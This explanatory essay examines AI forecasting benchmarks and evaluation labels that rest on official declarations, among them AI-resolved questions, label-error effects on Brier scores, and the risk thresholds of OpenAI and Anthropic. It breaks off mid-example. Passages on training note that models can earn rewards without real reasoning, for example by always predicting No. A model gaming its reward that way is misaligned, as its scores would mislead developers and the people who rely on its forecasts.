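Bosse and colleagues started with 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large US companies. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, AI agents turned these into 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each question's quality, its clarity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Keeping only questions with the top rating on all three and then removing duplicates left 1,499, all with deadlines between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

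| Topic | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and policy decisions | 22.5% | 337 |
| US government policy | 12.6% | 189 |
| The economy and financial markets | 11.7% | 176 |
| Security and diplomacy between countries | 11.2% | 168 |
| Court cases and official inquiries | 10.0% | 150 |
| Diplomacy over the war in Gaza | 8.1% | 121 |
| Sport and political events | 6.5% | 97 |
| Hurricanes and other extreme weather | 5.6% | 84 |
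| Oversight of Iran's nuclear program | 4.1% | 61 |
| Space launches and the rules for them | 3.9% | 58 |
| The COP30 climate talks | 1.9% | 29 |
| Elections | 1.9% | 29 |

The table groups questions by subject, so it doesn't give the share that resolve on official acts. The study prints examples for each topic. All five under regulation and all five under court cases concern official acts, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve an eye drug. Three of the five under US government policy rely instead on published counts, such as measles cases.

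Some topics have questions of both types. One hurricane question asked whether the 2025 Atlantic season would have at least four major hurricanes. Another asked whether the US weather agency NOAA would explicitly classify the season as above normal in an end-of-season communication by 31 December. If NOAA published nothing, the second question would resolve No regardless of how many storms there had been. On Iran, one question asked whether inspectors would enter the nuclear sites at Fordow or Natanz, and another asked whether the International Atomic Energy Agency would state that it could again account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

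The instructions to the AI question writers encourage this. They require a source that will definitely exist on 31 December and suggest replacing a vague event with a proxy, since "missile" is easier to define than "war". Both make questions easier to resolve, but they can widen the gap between the question and the underlying event.

Of the 1,499 questions, 436 resolved Yes (29.1%), 1,058 resolved No (70.6%) and five were annulled. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, because such institutions work slowly. The crowd repeatedly forecast No on famine declarations and was correct for a similar reason.

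They then compared five models available in late 2025. The models had web research from October to work with:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |
| Always answering 29% | 0.207 |
| Always answering 0% | 0.292 |

The last two rows follow from the share of Yes answers. Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of the questions, so its lead over GPT-5 is unlikely to be luck.

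### How accurate are AI resolvers?

In January 2026, three Gemini 3 Pro agents searched the web and resolved each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, which a Claude Opus 4.5 agent then decided. Where two of the three had agreed, it chose their answer 74% of the time.

A professional forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each. The AI resolvers had made four errors. They had marked one question Yes that should have been No, marked one No that should have been Yes, and failed to annul two that should have been annulled.

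Three of the 100 questions needed to be annulled, and the resolvers caught one of them. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one question, and the sources allowed by the rules didn't publish the necessary figures for the other two. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

Obscure official acts are especially hard to check because a resolver may take a lack of news as evidence that nothing happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under particular executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on search results instead of going through the sanctions database, as the question required. On a question about road-safety grants, Gemini accepted the "last updated" date on the current web page, while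 Claude Opus 4.5, with some prompts, found archived copies from the right period.

Using several agents tends to add little accuracy because they tend to make the same mistakes. The Yale thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* had three smaller models resolve 1,189 KalshiBench questions. Weighting their votes by confidence gave 83.4% accuracy, only one point better than the best model alone. Letting the models debate cut accuracy to about 76%, because models with right answers switched to the wrong answers of confident models. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. The thesis suggests sending the rest to human resolvers.

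In this test, accuracy means agreement with Kalshi. The thesis notes that KalshiBench's labels "reflect Kalshi's authoritative resolution judgments", whereas Nel treats them as unambiguous because Kalshi's criteria are legally binding. Binding rules make Kalshi's decision final, but a final decision can still be wrong, as with Hart's official scorer. The test always scores a disagreement with Kalshi as the model's mistake.

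### What random labelling errors do to a score

Let a be the distance between a forecast and the correct answer, so a forecast of 80% on a question that should resolve Yes has a = 0.2. The Brier score is a² if the label is correct and (1 − a)² if someone has flipped it. If a random share e of labels is flipped, the expected score is:

(1 − e)·a² + e·(1 − a)² = a² + e(1 − 2a)

A perfect forecaster has a = 0, so it scores e. If e is about 0.05, close to the study's estimated error rate, it would score about 0.05, more than three times the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

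This doesn't make the ranking unreliable, because random errors raise both models' scores by similar amounts. To see by how much, suppose the models are well calibrated. A calibrated forecast of q has an average error of 2q(1 − q) and an average squared error of q(1 − q), so the average a is twice the Brier score. If S is the reported score, the score with correct labels would be:

(S − e)/(1 − 4e)

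| | Reported | Corrected, e = 0.02 | Corrected, e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| Gap | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 |

Random errors therefore make models look worse than they are and slightly closer together. The column for 0.02 is the better estimate, because only two of the four errors in the sample were flipped labels. The other two were missed annulments, which had no correct answer to flip. Two flipped labels in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 7%.

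### Why a slow or cautious institution matters more

Label errors that all go in the same direction can change how models rank. Suppose 5% of labels say No when the answer should be Yes, and one model's forecasts on those questions are 15 points lower than another's. Each wrong label gives the lower forecast a relative gain of 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the advantage is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, equal to the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. If the errors went equally in both directions, the gains and losses would cancel out on average.

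A late or cautious declaring body has the same effect, even though nobody has mislabelled anything. The question correctly resolves No under its rules, although the event happened. Suppose the event has probability p, the hit rate is h and there are no false alarms. A forecaster who always knows whether the event happened, and ignores the institution, scores p(1 − h), where lower is better. One who always answers 0% scores p·h. Always answering 0% therefore scores better than knowing whether the event happened whenever the hit rate is below one half, as it was in the recession example.

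Models can also learn an institution's habits, but not which random labels will be wrong. A perfect forecaster who knew that 5% of labels were random errors could answer 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, but that would improve the expected score only from 0.05 to 0.0475. In the recession example, accounting for the NBER's delay more than halved the score. Adding more questions reduces the noise from random errors but doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the delay.

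A model can improve its Brier score just by favouring No. On FutureSearch's questions, the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. If a model's average forecast exceeds the share of Yes outcomes by b, lowering every forecast by b improves its Brier score by b². A model that averaged 42% could therefore gain about 0.016 by lowering every forecast by 13 points, without getting any better at telling which questions will resolve Yes.

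In its standard prompt, FutureEval tells its bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice, and human forecasters follow it too, but it means that a bot's good score on questions about slow institutions may partly come from the prompt.

Models sometimes put too much probability on Yes. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) describe a model that was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it answered No with 85% confidence. After reading headlines from April and May that such an increase was likely, it switched to Yes with 65% confidence and was wrong. Karkar and Chopra attribute the mistake to rumours and to the model underestimating institutional delay.

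### What does a good score show?

Answering the question about NOAA's classification of the hurricane season requires an estimate of how many storms there will be. It also requires information on whether NOAA usually publishes an end-of-season summary, when, and in what words. The forecast must also account for the question's rules, which require an explicit classification by 31 December. A model that is good at meteorology and one trained on NOAA's past press releases could get the same score for different reasons.

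Reporting declaration questions separately would help to distinguish them, but none of the benchmarks described here does so. Ye and colleagues compare nine earlier benchmarks on six features, such as whether models can search for news, but none of the features concerns what settles the answers. ForecastBench comes closest, because the half of its questions drawn from datasets contains only measurement questions, but the half drawn from markets mixes declarations with elections, sports and other topics.

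Other studies break scores down by topic. Karkar and Chopra tested four models on 25 questions in each of six categories. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports. Nel found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.172 on elections but 0.357 on "mentions", Kalshi contracts on whether someone will say particular words. This suggests that predicting what people will say is hard, but the result comes from 19 questions, and saying a word is different from issuing an official label.

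On many of FutureSearch's questions, predicting what an institution will do is useful in its own right, because the official act is the event people care about. An investor in the company behind the eye drug wants to know whether the FDA will approve it, and a government waiting for a loan payment wants to know whether the International Monetary Fund's board will release it. On such questions, a model that accounts for how slowly regulators work can make forecasts that people would pay for.

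The reply is weaker when the label stands for something that matters in its own right, such as hunger or an epidemic. Someone who trusts a model's famine warnings because of its high benchmark score is relying on a skill the benchmark may not have tested. Knowledge of an institution's habits can also go out of date. A model that had learned the WHO never declares an emergency before its committee meets would have made a confident but wrong forecast in May 2026.

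### Training on resolved questions

Developers also train models on resolved questions, so the same labels influence what models learn. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built 8,041 questions from news events and trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 of them. A separate resolver set each answer using news published after the forecast date. One question was whether the Trump administration would "officially announce" an end or suspension of 50% tariffs on Indian imports by a certain date.

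During training, the model answered each question eight times, and the training strengthened the reasoning behind answers that scored better than the average of the eight. On the 73% of training questions labelled No, those were the lower forecasts. The training therefore pushed the model towards a lower forecast even when the event had already happened and an institution was late to announce it, which is appropriate for predicting announcements but not for predicting events.

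The version trained on the Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165 on 965 new questions. This version also became slightly better at ranking questions by how likely they were to resolve Yes. The chance that it gave a random Yes question a higher probability than a random No question rose from 72.5% to 75.1%. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original, but lowering every forecast equally would not have raised this figure, so the change was more than a shift towards No. The study doesn't compare the gains on official announcements with those on other events.

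Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, identify two training problems that are likely to be worse for declarations. Similar events can be rare, which leaves little to learn from, and models can earn rewards without learning to reason properly. Confirmed famines are very rare, and a model can easily earn rewards by always predicting that an institution will miss its deadline. Lee and colleagues suggest also rewarding models for their answers to subquestions. A declaration question could have one subquestion about the event and another about the institution.

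In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained models on market prices instead of final answers. A one-in-six forecast of rolling a six is right, but any single roll will make it look too high or too low. Levy tested how much this randomness matters by using the answers to school maths problems as probabilities and rewarding a model according to random outcomes. In one run the model learned almost as well as it did with the exact answers, and in another it learned little.

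Levy then trained a small model on the prices of Polymarket's 512 most-traded yes-or-no questions. Its forecasts were closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices are less random than single outcomes, but on a declaration question they still estimate the chance of the official label, so a model trained on them learns to forecast the label rather than the event.

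Models may also pick up institutions' habits from ordinary training text. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four models' memory of 1,300 resolved Polymarket contracts and compared their forecasts on 1,350 open ones with market prices. Models forecast better when they correctly remembered similar past contracts, and worse when they confidently remembered the wrong outcome than when they remembered nothing. Better memory may not have caused the better forecasts, since both could come from having more training text on a subject.

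If memory does matter, news coverage could mislead models about declarations in particular. A model trained on loose accounts of the Gaza famine finding or the WHO's March 2020 statement on COVID-19 could be confident that these were formal declarations, when they were not, and so overestimate the chance of new ones.

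## What goes wrong when other AI evaluation labels are official decisions?

People also score AI models against official acts outside forecasting. Developers who can't observe what a model should predict often use an institution's record of it instead. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, for example, but police records show only whom the police arrested. A model can predict the records well but the facts badly, and its score won't show the difference because it is tested against the same records. AI companies now also issue labels about the dangers of their own models, and forecasters try to predict those labels.

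### Arrests and medical bills

Some US courts use COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after they were scored. Among defendants with no new offence on record, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides counted reoffending from police and court records.

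Arrest records miss many crimes. The FBI reported that in 2019 US police cleared 45.5% of the violent crimes and 17.2% of the property crimes they knew about, usually by arresting someone. Arrest labels, like famine classifications, therefore catch only some of the real cases, and the share they catch can differ between places. Suppose 40% of the people released in each of two districts reoffend, and the police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one district and 30% in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 24% and 12%. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly would, on average, rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous, although people in both districts are equally likely to reoffend.

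Fogliato and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied violent crimes in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Arrest rates varied widely by place and offence, and whether police were more likely to arrest Black or white offenders depended on the details of the crime. The error from using re-arrest to measure reoffending therefore doesn't always run in the direction people expect, and no single correction would remove it.

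*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a clearer case. Hospitals chose patients for extra care using a commercial program that predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients, but at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra care, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were.

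The researchers then trained new versions of the program on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the label was total costs, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second label is better, but it probably still understates illness among people with less access to care, because a person needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

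### Construct validity

Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is a quality, such as health or the risk of reoffending, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), where they argue that many harms from AI systems come from a mismatch between constructs and their measures.

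They describe several tests for a mismatch. A measure should cover the whole concept it is meant to measure, agree with other measures of it, and not respond to unrelated things. Medical spending fails the last test as a measure of illness, because it also depends on access to care. "The NBER has announced a recession by December" fails it as a measure of recession, because it also depends on how quickly a committee works. The label may still accurately record the announcement, so checking it for errors would not reveal the problem.

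Later work applied the same test to language models. Wallach and colleagues (2025) argued that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in the social sciences, and that researchers should define a concept precisely before choosing how to measure it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found widespread weaknesses in how designers defined what they were measuring and chose tasks to match. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

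In these cases the institution that makes the record is separate from the model's developer. But when an AI company assesses its own models, it writes the definition, runs the tests, issues the label and bears the consequences.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its process for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. In 2024 it covered cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion and model autonomy, each rated on a four-level scale from Low to Critical. Test results indicated a level, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then decided which level to assign. OpenAI could release a model only if its level after safeguards was Medium or lower.

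At the end of 2024 a website called AI Digest asked people to forecast these labels, along with benchmark scores and company revenues. The survey ran from 30 November to 20 January and drew 421 respondents. Its questions asked whether OpenAI would *report* a higher level by the end of 2025, before counting safeguards, so they were declaration questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later published an analysis of the results:

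| Category | Starting level | Level in the question | Median forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High or higher | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |

Accounts differ on the starting levels. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), an update by the survey's organisers, puts OpenAI's o1-preview at Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, its published report on the model's safety tests, puts both o1 and o1-preview at Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. The system card is right, and the survey's wording is consistent with it, since asking whether cybersecurity would reach Medium would have been pointless if it already had.

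The starting levels may have been too low. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz wrote that o1 scored so badly on many of the tests that he would not take them seriously as assessments. On college-level hacking challenges, for example, o1 solved 13% while the older o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the models could do. If testers draw out more of a model's ability the following year, its label can rise faster than the ability does.

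### How the questions resolved

The autonomy and cybersecurity questions resolved early. OpenAI rated its o3-mini model Medium on autonomy and Deep Research, its research report tool, Medium on cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) then replaced the rating scheme with one that has only two levels, High and Critical, and three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If no model had reached Medium on autonomy before that change, the autonomy question might have had no answer either.

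The change left the CBRN question in doubt, because its wording referred to a "pre-mitigation score" in a category that no longer existed. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it would resolve as ambiguous. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would "treat" the release as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model. The organisers eventually marked the question Yes.

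That decision had a large effect on the results. The median forecasts on the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Leaving out the CBRN question as ambiguous improves the average to 0.141. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, kept his name off the leaderboard because he was in charge of the resolutions.

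Epoch AI took the Yes as evidence that respondents had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts make dangerous weapons, and wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the bar. But a precautionary label is weak evidence of that capability, even if the capability may well have been there, because OpenAI had said it would apply the label without knowing whether it was. Readers easily miss this distinction. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, said OpenAI had classified the agent as having High capability, though it went on to explain correctly that the company believed there was a risk. OpenAI still used the cautious wording a year later, when it announced that it was "treating" its August 2026 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

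Some respondents had instead expected the company to underreport increases in risk, so they assumed a lower hit rate, h. Someone who gave the CBRN capability a 50% chance of arriving, and OpenAI a 60% chance of reporting it if it did, would have answered 30%, which was the median. Epoch AI thinks this explains only a small part of the forecasting error, because OpenAI had the same incentive to underreport in the other categories, where respondents gave higher probabilities. In biology, the company applied the label before it was sure the label was warranted. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), nine forecasters gave the same outcome a 40% chance.

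### The category that disappeared

The persuasion question had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The company said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion arguably fails the last condition, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

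Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion. Under the old rules, reaching the next level, High, would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered the risk. This gave the company a commercial reason to drop the category, though that may not have been its motive. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to the removal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" over a separate change to its testing of fine-tuned models.

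Because the category was removed, respondents who put persuasion at 80% and those who put it at 5% both got no Brier score. If companies tend to drop categories that are about to become inconvenient, the remaining questions will make increases in risk level look rarer than they are. One removed category can't establish such a pattern, but anyone using past resolutions to estimate a base rate should count the annulled questions too.

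### Did Anthropic announce that a model was ASL-3?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sets capability thresholds and links them to safeguards, which are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under the ASL-2 standard. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use to make weapons.

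Anthropic has to adopt the higher standard if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 under the second condition. It had not determined that the model had passed the threshold, but for the first time it could not clearly rule that out. It did rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the safeguards earlier because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold.

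This rule sets a low bar because it treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, whereas the IPC and the NBER committee set high bars. As in the signal detection example, activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 was therefore only modest evidence of a dangerous capability. Not activating it for Sonnet 4 was stronger evidence of safety, provided the tests were good.

A market on Manifold, where people trade with play money, was about the label itself. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* would resolve Yes if the company asserted this "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" before the end of 2025. After the activation, the market's creator planned to resolve it Yes the next morning. A trader objected that Anthropic was not claiming that Opus 4 was ASL-3, and quoted the company's statement that it had not yet determined this. The creator agreed that this was significant hedging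 and decided to wait for a final determination.

Waiting was the right decision under the rules, because the market had asked for an unhedged assertion about a model. The safeguards were still real, and they showed in May that Anthropic would start treating its models as dangerous. The market's definition also came from the first version of the policy, in which the levels described AI systems. By 2025 Anthropic applied them to safeguards, so it had little reason to say that a model "is" ASL-3. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one the company treated as if it had.

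Anthropic also keeps changing its terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists revisions on 31 March and 14 May 2025, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) is about "CBRN risk level 4" and stays open until 2036. Three forecasters have answered it, with an estimate of October 2027. A more recent forecasting question uses "CB-2" for Anthropic's next threshold in this area, so someone may have to decide whether the two labels mean the same thing.

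### A threshold met on expectation

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. In autumn 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it described its position on this threshold in a series of documents:

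- **2 November:** In an amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not found that any current model exceeded it and was still assessing the data, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*.
- **9 November:** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
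- **10 November:** In a second amendment, it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met. The reason was what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Zinner notes that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go. The policy allows this because its threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. The filing is therefore a forecast that counts as an official determination. Later evidence could show that the expected speed-up never came, but the determination would still have been made, just as a PHEIC would still have been declared if the outbreak soon died out.

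FutureSearch, the company behind the AI-written questions in the previous section, published a 78% forecast for *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*. The question resolves Yes if, by 21 May 2027, Anthropic formally states that a model has crossed a next-tier threshold, including the one for automated AI research, or activates equivalent safeguards.

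FutureSearch held that the filing did not immediately resolve the question Yes, as the headlines might have suggested, because the determination was about the company and named no model, and the latest system cards put current models below the threshold. It expected Yes to come mainly through safeguards, since Anthropic's published roadmap has targets in January 2027 and its next risk report is due around February. It attributed the 22% chance of No to delay and wording. For example, management might describe new measures as "policy updates" without announcing that it had activated next-tier safeguards.

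This reading fits the criteria but exposes a weakness in them. A single model may never cross a threshold defined by a company's rate of progress. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic increasingly assesses research acceleration for the company as a whole. One of the listed ways for the question to resolve Yes may therefore be nearly impossible, however fast the research goes.

### METR's outside assessment

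METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, five days before the second amendment. Using internal data from the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

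METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold both involve a doubling, but they differ. If AI caused most but not all of the speed-up, AI alone did not double the pace. AI systems also improve fastest on well-specified tasks, and the pace on open-ended work may be slower. So METR's observations are consistent with Anthropic's position that current models had not met the threshold, though they suggest the models were close to meeting it.

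A set of questions about Anthropic's research in early November 2026 would have had different answers:

| Question | Answer on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has an outside body estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before? | Yes, on well-specified tasks |
| Has Anthropic said that a current model meets its research threshold? | No |
| Has Anthropic said that it meets the threshold as a company? | Yes |
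| Has Anthropic made a next-tier declaration, as FutureSearch reads the term? | No |

METR's estimate is the best of these for judging how fast the research is going, because it quantifies the speed-up and comes from outside the company. But METR depended on Anthropic for the data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of material they can't see. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which suggests that the company's own statements had lagged behind the actual pace.

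### Who gains from declaring early or late?

A company that declares early that a model has reached a threshold may have to pay for safeguards sooner. At OpenAI, a model with High capability needs them before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Waiting to declare saves money and avoids delaying a release while competitors keep releasing models. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after publicly acknowledging the change. Goodhart's law applies here too, since a threshold that triggers expensive duties gives the company a reason to keep test results just below that threshold.

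Anthropic's position was different in November because it was selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original prospectus as saying that the core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. An investor who accepts that plan would welcome a statement that the research is accelerating. 杨 pointed out that the disclosure supports Anthropic's claim to a technical lead and also warns investors that safety limits could slow its business. Companies that sell shares can face lawsuits for omitting a material risk, which is another reason to disclose early.

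The filing may therefore have come sooner than it would have at a company with no investors to inform. We can't tell how much sooner, because METR's assessment also gave Anthropic a reason to act that month. Once a company is listed, the same legal caution could delay its next declaration. FutureSearch names this as one of the risks to its 78% forecast, since a newly public Anthropic may be more cautious about liability and formal declarations.

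None of these labels comes from a body as independent as those in earlier sections. The NBER committee gains nothing by declaring a recession, and the WHO's Emergency Committee consists of outside experts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company staff, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic's policy now includes external review of its risk reports, which lets outsiders disagree publicly, as METR did, but not change the label.

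### The AGI clause

A company that decides when its own technology has earned a label may have a financial interest in the decision. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under its early terms with Microsoft, its largest backer, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover the technology from then on. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

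In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so the label still affected large payments.

The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress, so declaring AGI would not end them. Microsoft's licence to the models and products still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. A forecaster who was asked in 2024 whether OpenAI would declare AGI had to consider how much the board could gain by doing so. Someone answering the same question today can mostly ignore the Microsoft contract, although OpenAI's definition of AGI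 has not changed.

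## How can such questions be written and scored better?

How to fix a question depends on whether it is ambiguous or misaligned, in Gil's terms, because tighter wording fixes only ambiguity. A question about whether the WHO will declare a PHEIC over a named virus is hardly ambiguous, but it is badly misaligned for someone who wants to know how many people will fall ill.

Gil also warns about uncompelling questions, which are too dull or unimportant to attract forecasters. This limits how far the other repairs can go on sites such as Metaculus, where people forecast mostly out of interest and may be driven away by a page of definitions and exceptions.

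### One famine, three questions

Take Um Baru, one of the two localities in Sudan's North Darfur that the IPC's February 2026 alert covered. Suppose an aid agency wants to know whether there will be a famine there in the first three months of 2027. It could ask in three ways:

- **Declaration:** By 30 June 2027, will the IPC publish a report that classifies Um Baru as in Famine (Phase 5), with solid or reasonable evidence, for any period between January and March 2027? Alerts, projections and "risk of Famine" statements do not count.
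- **Measurement:** Will the first weight-for-height survey of Um Baru with fieldwork between January and March 2027 find acute malnutrition in at least 30% of children under five? The platform annuls the question if nobody publishes such a survey by 30 June.
- **Panel:** On 1 July 2027, will at least three of five named specialists judge that Um Baru passed all three Famine thresholds at some point between January and March?

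The declaration question takes little work to resolve, because it only requires checking the IPC's reports. But if nobody can survey the district, the answer is likely to be No regardless of how many people are starving.

The measurement question depends on one number, so it can be resolved without waiting for a review committee. But it covers only one of the three thresholds, and surveys have sampling errors. If a survey of 500 children finds 34% malnourished, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 38%, and it is wider when surveyors sample whole villages, as they often do. A death-rate question would be closer to what people mean by famine, but noisier. Surveyors usually ask households who has died recently. At the IPC's threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day, a sample of 3,000 people would have an average of 54 deaths over 90 days. Chance could easily make that 40 or 68, which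 would give measured rates of 1.5 or 2.5.

Annulling the measurement question when there is no survey avoids a misleading No, but forecasters then estimate malnutrition on the assumption that surveyors can get in. The worst-hit districts may be the ones surveyors can't reach.

A panel can use whatever evidence exists, including clinic records and accounts from people who have fled, and it can rule on a fixed date. It is also the most expensive option. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. There are few specialists, and some may already advise the IPC, so their judgment may not be independent of the official one.

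| | Declaration | Measurement | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of resolving | Minutes | Minutes, if a survey exists | Days of specialists' time |
| Delay | Weeks or months after the data, and sometimes no ruling at all | Until the survey comes out | Fixed in advance |
| If nobody can run a survey | Probably No | Annulled | The panel uses other evidence |
| Who faces pressure | IPC analysts and reviewers | The survey team | Five named people |

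Governments that control access to the district can influence all three answers. Bettors would find the panel easiest to reach, because they could write to its members if the platform published their names. Keeping the names secret would protect the members, but forecasters would know less about how the members judge evidence.

Bettors can also manipulate a published number. Gil repeats a trader's account of a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count compared the account's total at the start and end of the week, so deletions lowered it. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a livestream and offered more if he deleted tweets, which he did. At least one trader made $30,000 and another lost $15,000. A malnutrition survey is much harder to change, but it is also vulnerable if one team produces the only number.

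One forecaster could honestly give three very different answers. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that Um Baru passes all three thresholds:

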